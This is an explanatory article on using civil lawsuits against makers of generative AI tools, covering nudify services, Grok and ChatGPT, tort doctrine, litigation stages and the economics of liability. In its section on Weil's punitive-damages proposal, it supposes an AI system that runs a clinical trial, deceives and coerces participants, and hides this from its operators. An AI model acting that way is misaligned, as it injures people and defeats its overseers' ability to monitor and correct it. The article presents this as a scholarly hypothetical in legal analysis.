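# Civil lawsuits against makers of generative AI tools as a means of governance

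## How a civil lawsuit can change an AI product

Generative AI tools produce text, images or video on request. In the past few years, people harmed by these tools have begun to sue the companies that build or run them ("toolmakers"), as have cities and states acting for the public. The defendants include the developers of the chatbots ChatGPT and Grok, the image model Stable Diffusion, and Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. They also include small "nudify" services that turn ordinary photos into fake nudes. Grok's developer, xAI, has been part of SpaceX since February 2026 and is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence.

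The plaintiff in a civil lawsuit, the party who sues, can win money or a court order, but not a prison sentence. A judge can order a company to change its product, or the company can decide that changing it costs less than losing the next case. People disagree about whether this is a good way to govern AI, and much of the disagreement depends on ordinary features of American law and procedure.

### The tools and the harm

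Some of the suits concern what chatbots tell their users. Many others concern sexual images, which two kinds of tool produce. A nudify service is a website, app or bot whose single function is to turn an uploaded photo of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image. A general image model draws almost anything from a written description, and many can also alter part of an existing photo. Steel (2026), in *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*, mentions legitimate uses of the same techniques, such as ageing a face for forensic work or trying on clothes before buying them. Whether a general model will also produce a fake nude of a classmate depends largely on its safeguards, meaning refusals, filters, age limits and restrictions on access.

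A company whose image tool has other uses can obey a court order to block sexual images of real people and still have a product to sell. The same order would put a nudify service out of business, so its operator has a strong incentive to ignore it.

The result is usually called nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means sexual images of a real person made or shared without their consent. If the person is under 18, the image is also child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

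On 18 November 2026 several US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about advertisements for nudify apps. Their letter, which Senator Wyden's office (2026) published, cites three surveys that measure quite different things.

The letter's figure comes from a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. *In Deep Trouble* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2024) reports that 15% of public high school students had *heard of* AI-generated NCII depicting someone associated with their school in the 2023–24 school year. The sample was 1,316 students, according to the group's slides (Center for Democracy & Technology, 2024). A whole school can hear about a single incident, so the figure is not the share of students who were victims. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports 12% a year later. The three-point difference is close to the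 margin of error for samples of this size, so it may not reflect a real decline.

Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) is the better source on actual victims in the United States. Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in autumn 2024, and 6% said someone had made a deepfake nude of them. The researchers think this is an undercount, since some victims never learn that the image exists and others will not disclose it.

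The third and largest figure comes from UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026), which reports that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries "disclosed" that someone had turned their images into sexual deepfakes in the past year. The senators repeat the word "disclosed", which is misleading because the total is an estimate. Interviewers spoke to about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each country, and the researchers scaled the national rates up to the whole population. In some of the countries, the rate was one child in 25.

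In Steel's survey of 557 American teenagers, a far higher share, 36.3%, reported that someone had made a nonconsensual image of them. But Steel's sample was probably unusual. The participants came from a commercial panel, only 967 of the 9,098 parents who saw the consent form agreed, and 55% of the teenagers said they had used a nudify tool on a picture of themselves. By contrast, in Common Sense Media's *Pornography and Sexual Content* (2026), a nationally representative survey of 1,314 teenagers, 8% had ever created AI sexual content of any kind. Its other results are much closer to Thorn's. 44% of teenagers had seen sexual content that they believed AI had made, and about a quarter of those, or roughly one in ten teenagers overall, had seen it depicting themselves or someone they knew.

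For adults, the senators cite research by the American Sunlight Project, which found that sexually explicit deepfakes had targeted one in six women in Congress.

### Who can sue

A victim can sue over her own injury if she has standing, which means she is connected to the matter and was harmed by it. Parents or guardians sue on behalf of children, and courts sometimes let victims of sexual abuse use a pseudonym, because naming them in a public complaint could add to the harm.

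In a class action, one or a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone with the same grievance. The Congressional Research Service's primer *Class Action Lawsuits* explains that this is attractive because many small claims add up to a sum large enough for lawyers to take the case in return for a share. The judgment binds every member of the class.

A state attorney general sues on behalf of the state and doesn't need an individual victim as a plaintiff. Attorneys general usually rely on consumer protection statutes or on the state's interest in its residents' welfare. Cities have narrower powers, which depend on state law. A city may sue over a public nuisance or its own losses, and some states, including California, let certain city attorneys enforce consumer statutes in the name of the people of the state. Public lawyers can bring cases that would never be profitable for a private firm,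 but they are elected or answer to elected officials, and they have other priorities and limited staff.

### Claims and defences

Most private claims against makers of AI tools fall under tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains that tort law is mainly state law and that judges developed much of it case by case. A California court's ruling about chatbots therefore does not bind a Texas court.

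*Negligence* is carelessness that causes injury. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury the law recognises. The injury must be one that would not have happened without the breach, and the connection between the two must be direct enough, which typically means that the defendant could have anticipated the harm. When someone uses an AI tool to make a fake nude, the user's choice comes between the toolmaker's conduct and the victim's injury, so the parties are likely to fight hard over whether the connection is direct enough.

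Under *strict liability*, a defendant can owe damages even after taking every reasonable precaution. The most prominent form is *product liability*, under which a commercial seller is liable for injuries caused by a defect in a product's design, manufacture or warnings. It covers injured third parties as well as buyers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014). This matters for fake nudes because the person depicted has usually never used the tool. It is contested whether a generative model is a "product" and what would make one defective.

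*Public nuisance* is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public. Blocked highways and polluted rivers are the traditional examples. Governments bring most public nuisance suits, and a private person can sue only after suffering a different kind of harm from the rest of the public.

A *consumer protection* claim rests on a statute against unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that advertises a chatbot as safe for children while knowing that it is not would be an obvious target. This is not strictly a tort claim, and a state can often win without proving that any particular person was injured.

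A single complaint often combines tort claims with statutory ones. In a tort claim, the plaintiff asks a judge to fit a new harm into an existing legal category. In a statutory claim, a legislature has already defined the wrong and decided who may enforce the law. Some statutes let injured people sue, which is called a private right of action, while others leave enforcement to officials. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025, which criminalises certain disclosures of intimate images and requires platforms to remove them, is enforced by officials. A plaintiff's win under a statute is therefore weak evidence that tort law alone could have governed the product.

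Toolmakers have two defences that makers of ladders and lawnmowers rarely need. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, generally shields online services from liability as publishers of content that others provide. It does not cover content that the company itself helped to create or develop, which is why plaintiffs stress that the toolmaker's own model generated the image. (Its application to advertising raises separate problems.)

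The First Amendment limits both civil liability and criminal punishment for speech, because a court that awards damages exercises government power. The maker of an AI tool can argue that its model's output is protected speech, or that the threat of damages would lead it to suppress lawful material along with the unlawful. Exceptions to this protection include obscenity and sexual abuse images of real children.

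### What a court can order

Compensatory damages are meant to restore the plaintiff, as far as money can, to the position they were in before the harm. They cover direct costs, such as therapy bills or lost wages, and also pain and mental anguish, which have no market price. In a case about fake nudes, mental anguish may make up nearly all of the claim.

Courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation to punish especially bad conduct and deter others. According to advice for journalists on the federal judiciary's website, U.S. Courts, these damages are generally available only if a statute authorises them, while the Congressional Research Service describes them as an exceptional remedy in tort suits generally. The second description is more useful for tort claims because most states allow punitive damages without a specific statute, though many cap them.

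A civil penalty is a sum set by statute, usually for each violation, that the defendant pays to the government. How the court counts violations can matter more than the amount set for each one. If the penalty were $2,500 per violation, the maker of an app that had produced 10,000 illegal images would owe $25 million if the court counted each image, but only $2,500 if it counted them all as one violation.

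An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and it is the remedy that can directly change the product. A judge could require a toolmaker to block a type of request, verify ages or withdraw a feature. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without notifying the defendant, normally for no more than 14 days. A preliminary injunction requires notice and can last until trial. If the plaintiff wins, the judge can issue a permanent one. A court can enforce an injunction only as far as its power over the defendant extends, and the judge must write the order precisely enough to tell later whether the company has obeyed.

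### From complaint to appeal

The case begins when the plaintiff files a complaint, which sets out the facts she alleges, her legal claims and the relief she wants. Federal courts hear it if it involves federal law, or if the parties come from different states and dispute more than $75,000. Otherwise it goes to a state court, where the stages are similar. Complaints are normally public, so a well-known company can first come under pressure within days of the filing, before the plaintiff has proved anything. Reporters quote the worst allegations, other victims recognise their own experience, and investors and business customers ask questions.

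In federal court, the defendant generally has 21 days to answer. A defendant who was properly notified and does not respond can lose by default judgment. A company with lawyers will more often file a motion to dismiss, arguing that the court has no authority over it, that the plaintiff lacks standing, or that the law recognises no such claim even if every allegation is true. Toolmakers usually raise Section 230 and the First Amendment in this motion. If the judge dismisses every claim, the case ends before the company has to hand over internal documents. If the judge denies the motion, the plaintiff can continue the case, but headlines often wrongly present such rulings as findings against the company.

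Discovery comes next. Each side must hand over relevant documents and let the other's lawyers question its witnesses under oath. In an AI case, the documents might include test results, user complaints, and messages in which staff discussed a safeguard and decided against it. In *Twombly*, a 2007 antitrust case, the Supreme Court observed that the expense of discovery pushes defendants to settle even "anemic" claims. The Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *Supreme Court's Twombly Decision Should Benefit Defendants In Many Commercial Cases* quotes this passage with evident sympathy for the defendants. A company that knows its emails are damaging has another reason to settle. The public may never see those emails, since reporters have no right to attend depositions and the evidence the parties exchange does not automatically enter the trial record.

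If the plaintiff wants to represent a class, the judge must certify it, usually after some discovery. The members must be numerous and share common legal or factual questions, and in most suits for damages those questions must outweigh the individual ones. Companies resist certification because it can greatly increase the damages they face. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and would prevent 100 people from each suffering a $200,000 injury. If only five of them would sue and win, the safeguard saves the company $1 million in damages, and a company that considers only money will not install it. If a class action covers all 100, the safeguard saves $20 million. Critics answer that class actions put the same pressure on innocent defendants; the Congressional Research Service's *Class Action Lawsuits* overview for the 115th Congress records the charge that such suits "shakedown" businesses.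 Victims of fake nudes may also struggle to win certification, because each image, user and injury is different.

Either side can then ask for summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. According to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*, judges encourage settlement to avoid the expense and delay of a trial. The vast majority of federal civil cases end before trial. A settlement can change a product more than a verdict can, since a company may promise changes that a judge would have hesitated to impose. But private settlements are often confidential, so outsiders who notice a new filter may not be able to tell whether the company agreed to add it as part of a settlement.

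At trial the plaintiff must show that her account is more likely than not, a much lower standard than the criminal one of proof beyond reasonable doubt. In the year to June 2026, the median federal civil case that reached trial took 33.7 months to get there, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lawsuits Against the Federal Government* (2026), and more than a quarter of civil cases had been pending for over three years. A toolmaker may have replaced the disputed model several times before trial. A preliminary injunction is the main way for a plaintiff to get a change sooner.

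The loser can appeal, and the median federal appeal takes just over ten months from notice to decision. A plaintiff can appeal at once if the judge dismisses her whole case, but a company that loses its motion to dismiss must generally go through discovery and wait for a final judgment. Either side can immediately appeal an order that grants or refuses an injunction. An appellate ruling can also affect companies outside the case, because a federal appeals court's reading of Section 230 binds every federal trial court in its region. A jury's verdict or a settlement sets no precedent. Each state's highest court has the final say on that state's tort law.

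## The case for suing toolmakers

David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, began looking into nudify services after two of his top litigators, both mothers of teenage daughters, texted him an article about girls targeted with AI-generated pornography. He told Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that he was surprised nobody had gone after the websites before. He said victims had almost no recourse of their own because they can rarely find out which website made an image, and nobody can remove every copy.

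Jay Jones, Virginia's attorney general, has a more political reason. He sued over Grok in November 2026 and told Politico that attorneys general must "hold the line when Congress has refused to act", according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk's AI hauled into court over sexual deepfakes* (2026). Jones, a Democrat, blames Republican control of Congress. Congress did pass the Take It Down Act in 2025, but that law covers people who publish intimate images and platforms that carry them, so his criticism is fair with respect to the companies whose tools make the images.

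Lieff Cabraser, the law firm representing three victims in a proposed class action over Grok, emphasizes profit. It alleges that xAI refused to install the protections against CSAM that every other major AI company uses. The firm says that when the scale of the problem became public, xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers and advertised a "Spicy Mode" as a premium benefit. In other cases, xAI has responded that its protections are adequate and that individual users got around them.

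These plaintiffs, and the scholars who favour liability, argue that existing law covers the harm, that its standards adapt as the technology changes, that lawsuits uncover what a company knew, and that companies will try to prevent harm if they have to pay for it.

### Existing law and moving standards

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that AI developers owe a duty of reasonable care whether or not a legislature acts. In one example, a company releases a powerful model without checking how people might misuse it, and a criminal uses it to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. The company may be liable if the misuse was foreseeable. Many AI companies have themselves warned of serious misuse, which makes it harder for them to argue that it was unforeseeable. The same reasoning applies to fake nudes,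 perhaps more easily, because that misuse is so common. But some courts have shielded gun makers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, and states may differ over AI developers too.

These cases also rely on existing law beyond tort. The class action over Grok relies on California law and two federal statutes: Masha's Law, which lets victims of child sexual exploitation sue, and the Trafficking Victims Protection Act. Congress passed both statutes before AI image generators existed. Virginia and Oregon rely on consumer protection law and laws against child sexual abuse material.

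A regulator has to rewrite its rules when the technology changes, but a jury in a negligence case asks what a reasonably careful company would have done at the time. Courts generally treat a failure to follow industry practice as strong evidence of carelessness. A filter that was unusual three years ago can become part of reasonable care once most competitors have it, which is why the Grok plaintiffs emphasize what other companies do. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force for this reason. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that an industry may find it harder to lobby courts in many states than to lobby a single agency.

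Courts can take a long time to set standards for AI companies, because most viable tort claims settle and judges get few chances to explain what reasonable care requires. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, thinks the norms of AI are too new for tort law to be a sensible basis for governing it. Weil (2025) disputes this view in *The Case for AI Liability*.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, is one of the main advocates of AI liability, but he argued in an October 2026 article, *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, that existing law isn't enough. One of his complaints is that negligence law requires developers to take only well-established precautions, and nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. He would apply strict liability instead, as courts already do to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as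 blasting with dynamite. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks Weil underrates negligence. Weil argues that a court cannot find a developer negligent if no known precaution would have prevented the harm. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan replies that the decision to release the system can itself be negligent. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.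 His reply is convincing at least for chatbots that encourage suicide, since few juries would accept that excuse.

### What the company knew

A plaintiff can use discovery to obtain documents and testimony that journalists and researchers cannot demand. In a negligence case, she has a strong reason to look for them because she must prove that the company was careless. Ramakrishnan cites evidence that private lawsuits have helped start car recalls. He also cites studies in which litigation deterred companies more by damaging their reputations than by costing them money.

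The suits over ChatGPT suggest what plaintiffs look for in discovery. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleges that the chatbot encouraged him. According to the complaint, OpenAI brought forward the launch of its GPT-4o model to beat Google by a day and squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. The complaint also alleges that Sam Altman, the chief executive, overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly, including for its effects on users' mental health, and that the model passed. The allegations became public as soon as the estate filed its original complaint, but documents and testimony from discovery could show whether they are true.

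The same prospect can make a company reluctant to look for problems. If its own tests reveal a risk, a plaintiff can later use them to show that the company knew about the risk, and ask for punitive damages. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying because society depends on AI companies to discover what their models can do.

Liability can even encourage companies to release models in a riskier way. A company that runs a model on its own servers can log what users do with it. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, there may be no log, and a victim will struggle to prove which model harmed her. Ramakrishnan's example is a cyberattack, but a fake nude made on a home computer raises the same difficulty. He suggests legislatures could increase damages when a company failed to investigate or disclose the harm, though he doubts this would be enough without regulation.

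### When a safeguard pays for itself

Some of the harm from an AI product falls on people who neither bought nor sold it. The person shown in a fake nude is usually one of them, so the price of the tool does not reflect the harm to her. Economists call this a negative externality, and the textbook remedy is to make whoever causes the harm pay for it.

A tax is one way to do that. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, thinks a tax suits carbon emissions because the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide is fairly easy to estimate, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular car. He expects the reverse with AI, where the risk from a model is hard to measure in advance but a victim can often trace her injury to a specific system. Chiu found that victims of nudify websites often cannot. Liability also leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which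 probably understands its product better than legislators do. "I don't think Congress knows better," Weil said on the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024).

In the simplest model of deterrence, a company adopts a safeguard if it costs less than the liability the company expects to avoid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an image company could install a better filter for $3 million, and that the filter would reduce the number of people users make fake nudes of from 400 to 100. A jury would value each victim's harm at $50,000. If every victim sues and wins, the filter lowers the damages the company pays from $20 million to $5 million. Spending $3 million saves $15 million, so the company installs the filter.

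Suppose only one victim in ten sues and wins. The company pays $2 million in damages without the filter and $500,000 with it, so the filter saves $1.5 million, half of what it costs. The harm is the same as before, but a company that considers only money will leave the filter out. At least one victim in five would have to recover damages for the filter to pay for itself. The share of fake-nude victims who do so could be much lower, since some never learn that the image exists.

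Courts could make up for this by awarding more to the victims who do sue. If one in ten victims recovers damages, awards of ten times the harm would restore the full $15 million incentive. Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that this is the usual economic argument for punitive damages, which applies when a defendant has harmed many people and most of them are unlikely to sue successfully.

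Larger awards do not help if the company can't pay them. Suppose again that every victim sues, but the company has only $5 million. Without the filter, it owes $20 million, hands over everything and closes. If it buys the filter, it has $2 million left, owes $5 million and closes anyway, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to buy the filter. A small nudify operator may well be in this position.

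A much bigger company can face the same problem if the possible harm is large enough. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a 2% chance of causing $200 billion in damage. It can spend $10 million on safety to reduce the chance to 1%, $50 million to reduce it to 0.5%, or $200 million to reduce it to 0.1%. The $200 million programme is by far the best for society, because it costs $150 million more than the middle one and avoids a further $800 million in expected harm. But the developer can't lose more than its $5 billion. Under strict liability, its expected cost with the cheapest programme is $60 million, made up of $10 million for the programme and $50 million for the 1% chance of losing $5 billion. The middle programme comes to $75 million and the most expensive to $205 million, so the developer chooses the cheapest.

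Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here because a careful company might not have to pay at all. On his own numbers, this holds only if a jury would accept the $50 million programme as reasonable care. The developer's total cost then falls from $75 million to $50 million, and that programme becomes its best choice. If the jury would insist on the $200 million programme, the developer still does better to spend $10 million and risk losing everything.

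### Weil's proposal for harms too large to pay

When an AI system causes an accident that its developer can pay for, Weil proposes charging the developer for the larger, uninsurable catastrophe it risked. He calls a risk uninsurable if it could cause more damage than the company and its insurers could pay, or could leave no working courts to sue in. He set out the proposal in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which the Oregon Law Review is due to publish under a new title. On the podcast he said that insurance policies tend to cover at most around $10 billion, although his paper assumed a limit of $1 trillion.

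His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It has trouble recruiting people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its operators. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. They sue, and the jury also considers that a system willing to deceive its operators might have waited for a chance to do something far worse.

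Suppose the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion. The court adds this amount as punitive damages and divides it among the 100 plaintiffs, so each receives $20 million on top of her $100,000.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the general formula for one plaintiff's share:

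S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected uninsurable harm, here $2 billion. CP is the plaintiff's own compensation and CT is the total harm the company can be expected to pay for. Here CP/CT is one hundredth. The last fraction, EP/EA, depends on how much precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of a catastrophe. EP is the elasticity for her injury. It is 1 if halving the expected injury would also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if halving the expected injury would reduce that risk by only 10%. EA is the average elasticity across all the injuries. If the elasticity for her injury equals the average, the fraction is 1 and she receives $20 million. If it is half the average, she receives $10 million.

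The last fraction is meant to stop a company from preventing small, embarrassing accidents while ignoring the larger danger. It also means the proposal would do little for victims of fake nudes. A nudity filter does nothing to prevent an AI-assisted bioweapon, so there would be hardly any catastrophic risk to charge for. These victims have a better claim to punitive damages on the more usual ground that most victims never sue.

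American courts would have to change a good deal to adopt Weil's proposal. They normally require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, and are reluctant to award many times the compensation. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. He also acknowledges that no court has based punitive damages on a disaster that did not happen. He thinks state courts have the power to make these changes, but that legislation is more likely and would let companies know the rules in advance. The argument that lawsuits need no new law therefore does not hold for the most ambitious version of liability.

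### Objections to the proposal

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) argues that such awards may violate the constitutional right to due process. It also argues that smaller harms that reliably accompany uninsurable risks may be hard to find, and that the signal to companies would be too noisy to make them much more careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) partly supports Weil's premise, because it expects precautions against ordinary catastrophes to reduce existential risks too, to the extent that the two are correlated.

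A jury would find it hard to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury has seen how the system failed. The jury would hear from experts on both sides and judge the risk as a reasonable developer should have seen it at the time. His argument doesn't require each jury to be accurate, so long as juries' estimates aren't consistently too high or too low. The economist Robin Hanson has instead suggested a fixed formula that would increase the damages according to how many items on a list of danger signs the accident matched. This would leave juries less discretion, but Weil considers the formula arbitrary and thinks many of the signs are matters of degree.

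Other critics object to making developers pay for all the harm. Ramakrishnan points out that AI also benefits people who never pay for it, so a company that pays for all the harm but receives only some of the benefits may hold back a useful model. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, has modelled AI that both attackers and defenders can use. In the abstract, reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026), he finds that if the service is worth providing, a monopoly provider should sometimes bear part of the liability but never all of it. Weil would rather subsidise the benefits directly than let companies impose risks on others for free.

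The most serious problem is that a smaller accident may never happen. Commenters on Weil's summary of the paper raised this, and he agreed that the scheme works poorly if developers expect such "warning shots" to be rare. His clinical trial example avoids the problem by treating the accident as certain. If the accident had a one in ten chance, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The formula can correct for this if CT is the compensable harm expected before deployment, because a smaller CT makes each award larger. But Weil suggests having juries estimate CT from the harm the system actually did, and then the developer would again expect to pay too little.

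Weil's remedy is to require liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous systems. A developer would start paying for risk on deploying a system, and an overconfident developer would have to persuade a more cautious insurer to cover it. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that insurers may be unable to cover such uncertain risks. Under Weil's rule, a developer that could not find an insurer would have to raise the money from its investors or keep the system off the market.

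## The case for legislation first, and the case for holding users responsible

Weil's plan for lawsuits also needs legislation, because it would take a statute to make every AI developer carry liability insurance. Some critics want lawmakers or regulators to act first and set the rules before anyone suffers harm. Others argue that the wrongdoer is the user, such as a person who makes a fake nude of a classmate, and that suing the toolmaker mostly burdens people who have done nothing wrong.

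### Four tests for choosing between lawsuits and rules

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, wrote the standard comparison of liability, where the injurer pays afterwards, and regulation, where an authority restricts the activity beforehand. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), he named four things that decide which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that liability suits the typical accident, but that serious hazards to health or the environment need direct controls.

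A small nudify operator and a large developer come out very differently on these tests.

Lawsuits have an advantage over legislation when the defendant is a large developer because, as Weil points out, companies understand their products better than legislators do. The developer can measure how often its filter misses a fake nude and how often it blocks a swimwear advertisement by mistake. Lawmakers have little to find out about a nudify service, since its product is undressing people and they can learn that from its home page.

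This argument from knowledge supports strict liability better than it supports negligence. Under negligence, a jury has to decide which filter a reasonable company would have used, which takes much of the knowledge that officials supposedly lack. Strict liability leaves that question to the company.

The two defendants differ even more clearly in their ability to pay. A small nudify operator that owes more than it has can close, while a company as large as xAI's parent could pay 10,000 victims $50,000 each. Even a company that size may be unable to pay for the trillion-dollar catastrophes Weil describes. A rule that applies in advance doesn't depend on whether the company can compensate people later.

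The chance of a lawsuit also differs between nudify websites and Grok. Chiu found that victims of nudify websites often cannot tell which site made the image. Grok answered many requests in public on the social network X, where a victim could see both the request and the tool that carried it out. But some victims never learn that an image exists, whichever company's model produced it, and that is a good reason to want rules for large developers too.

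Courts act only after someone is hurt, whereas inspectors have to check careful companies as well as careless ones. Liability therefore costs little to administer when accidents are rare. Fake nudes are not rare, and if even 1% of the 1.2 million children in UNICEF's estimate sued separately, there would be 12,000 cases. A ban on nudify services would be easy to write and enforce, since inspectors would only need to check whether a service undresses people in images. A regulator overseeing a general model would have to test each new version against the latest tricks users had found, though it would have only a few large developers to inspect.

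All four tests favour a ban on nudify services. For large developers, knowledge and ability to pay favour lawsuits, and the other two tests could favour either approach. But the tests leave out enforcement. An operator who is anonymous, abroad and short of money can ignore a fine as easily as a court judgment. A ban will achieve more than a lawsuit only if officials can also prosecute the operator or put pressure on the companies that host the service and process its payments.

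Joshua Schwartzstein and Andrei Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, make a different argument for rules, which applies mainly to companies that do useful things. Because courts make mistakes, a company cannot be sure that its precautions will satisfy a jury, and the risk discourages it from offering products that would benefit other people more than they benefit the company. Schwartzstein and Shleifer propose assessing the danger in advance and setting a safety standard. A company that met the standard would be immune from tort suits in some situations and would face lower penalties in others.

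In most American states, breaking a safety statute counts as negligence, but obeying one does not generally protect a company. Under the Schwartzstein and Shleifer approach, by contrast, an image developer might earn immunity by blocking edits that undress real people and passing an outside test. Companies would then know how to avoid liability. But a developer with immunity has little reason to install better filters invented later, whereas the standard of reasonable care would rise as filters improved.

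### Who gets to make the rules

The political objection to governing by lawsuit predates generative AI. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2010) describe a decades-long debate, spurred partly by tobacco litigation. In November 1998, the major cigarette companies settled with 46 states for more than $200 billion and accepted limits on their advertising. Congress had failed to pass a similar package five months earlier.

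Robert Reich, a former Labor Secretary, said that the era of big government was over and the era of "regulation through litigation" had begun. At a Manhattan Institute conference, James Wootton of the US Chamber of Commerce, which campaigns to limit lawsuits, noted that many people had thought Reich supported this approach. Reich had since described lawsuits by governments as a threat. W. Kip Viscusi, an economist on the conference's first panel, edited a book on the subject, *Regulation through litigation* (2002).

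Critics complain that a judge, or two sets of lawyers negotiating a settlement, can set policy for a whole industry without anyone voting on it. In *Government Regulation and Private Litigation*, Victor Schwartz and Christopher Appel argue that courts should keep rejecting attempts to make policy this way, and discuss suits against gun manufacturers, lead paint companies, greenhouse gas emitters and food producers. A lawsuit also puts only one set of facts before the court. The death of Adam Raine may or may not be typical of what happens when unhappy teenagers talk to ChatGPT, but a ruling about it would affect all of them.

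Some of this criticism concerns government agencies. Morriss and Dorchak studied three decades of the Environmental Protection Agency's choices about heavy-duty diesel engines. They argue that an agency free to choose between writing a rule and bringing a lawsuit can escape limits that Congress and the president have placed on it. A Mercatus Center paper adds that agencies must meet due process requirements and face some political accountability when they make rules or decide cases in the ordinary way, but regulation by litigation guarantees neither.

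City attorneys and attorneys general are in a similar position when they sue AI companies. Suppose a state settles with a chatbot developer that agrees to verify every user's age. The change could affect adults across the country who had no chance to comment on it, and most of them cannot vote in that state. The objection has much less force against a victim who wants compensation for her own injury, a kind of case that courts have decided for centuries.

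Defenders of litigation say the contrast with democratic lawmaking is overdrawn. Bernstein (2025) points out that courts and agencies both put statutes into effect and are both staffed through a mixture of political appointment and protected tenure. Congress has often wanted lawsuits. The introduction to *Regulation in a Litigious State*, The Regulatory Review's interview with the legal scholar Robert Kagan, notes that Congress has written regulatory statutes that authorise private people to enforce them in court. *Legislating for Litigation*, a California Law Review article, argues that relying on private suits is associated with a larger policy-making role for Congress, since power moves away from the bureaucracy.

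This is a good answer for the claim against xAI under Masha's Law, because Congress decided that victims should be able to bring it. It is a weaker answer for public nuisance or design defect, where judges would be extending their own doctrines to a new technology. But a legislature that dislikes the result can change it. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, give two examples. In 1986 Congress limited drug companies' liability for childhood vaccines and set up a separate compensation scheme for the injured, and in 1994 it exempted makers of small aircraft from liability for planes more than 18 years old.

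In both cases an industry wanted protection. Teenagers depicted in fake nudes have fewer lobbyists than the companies do, so a mistake in the companies' favour may last longer than a mistake against them. Anyone who prefers legislation still has to say what victims should do until it passes, and a judge can't dismiss a lawsuit just because Congress hasn't acted yet.

### The user as the wrongdoer

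xAI stated the case for blaming users in July 2026, in a complaint against one of its own. "There are bad people in the world," it wrote, according to the extract in Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). xAI pointed out that its terms forbid undressing real people and sexualizing children. In 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which led to at least 244 arrests.

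The moral argument for holding users responsible is that the user chooses the victim, uploads her photo and types the request, usually knowing that she hasn't agreed. Few people would blame a camera company for a voyeur's photographs.

Another argument against making companies pay for misuse is that they would block some legitimate uses too, because wrongly refusing a request costs them far less than a lawsuit. Elon Musk once asked Grok to put his own head on a picture of the actor Ben Affleck in a bikini, and called the result "perfect". A filter that refused to put any real person in a bikini would stop people from making such jokes about themselves, and would hinder swimwear retailers, cartoonists and people editing their own holiday photos.

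Mike Masnick, who founded the technology site Techdirt and has long defended legal protection for online services, objects to Minnesota's ban on nudify technology on free speech grounds. In Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026), he says that nudify apps deserve social shunning but that the ban, which xAI is challenging, is far too broad. A law that restricts speech because of its content normally has to pass *strict scrutiny*, which means it must serve a compelling government interest, be narrowly tailored to that interest, and use the least restrictive means available. In 2020, Minnesota's supreme court applied this test and upheld an earlier law against sharing private sexual images. According to Masnick, that law met the test because it covered only a narrow, harmful category and exempted cases unlikely to do harm.

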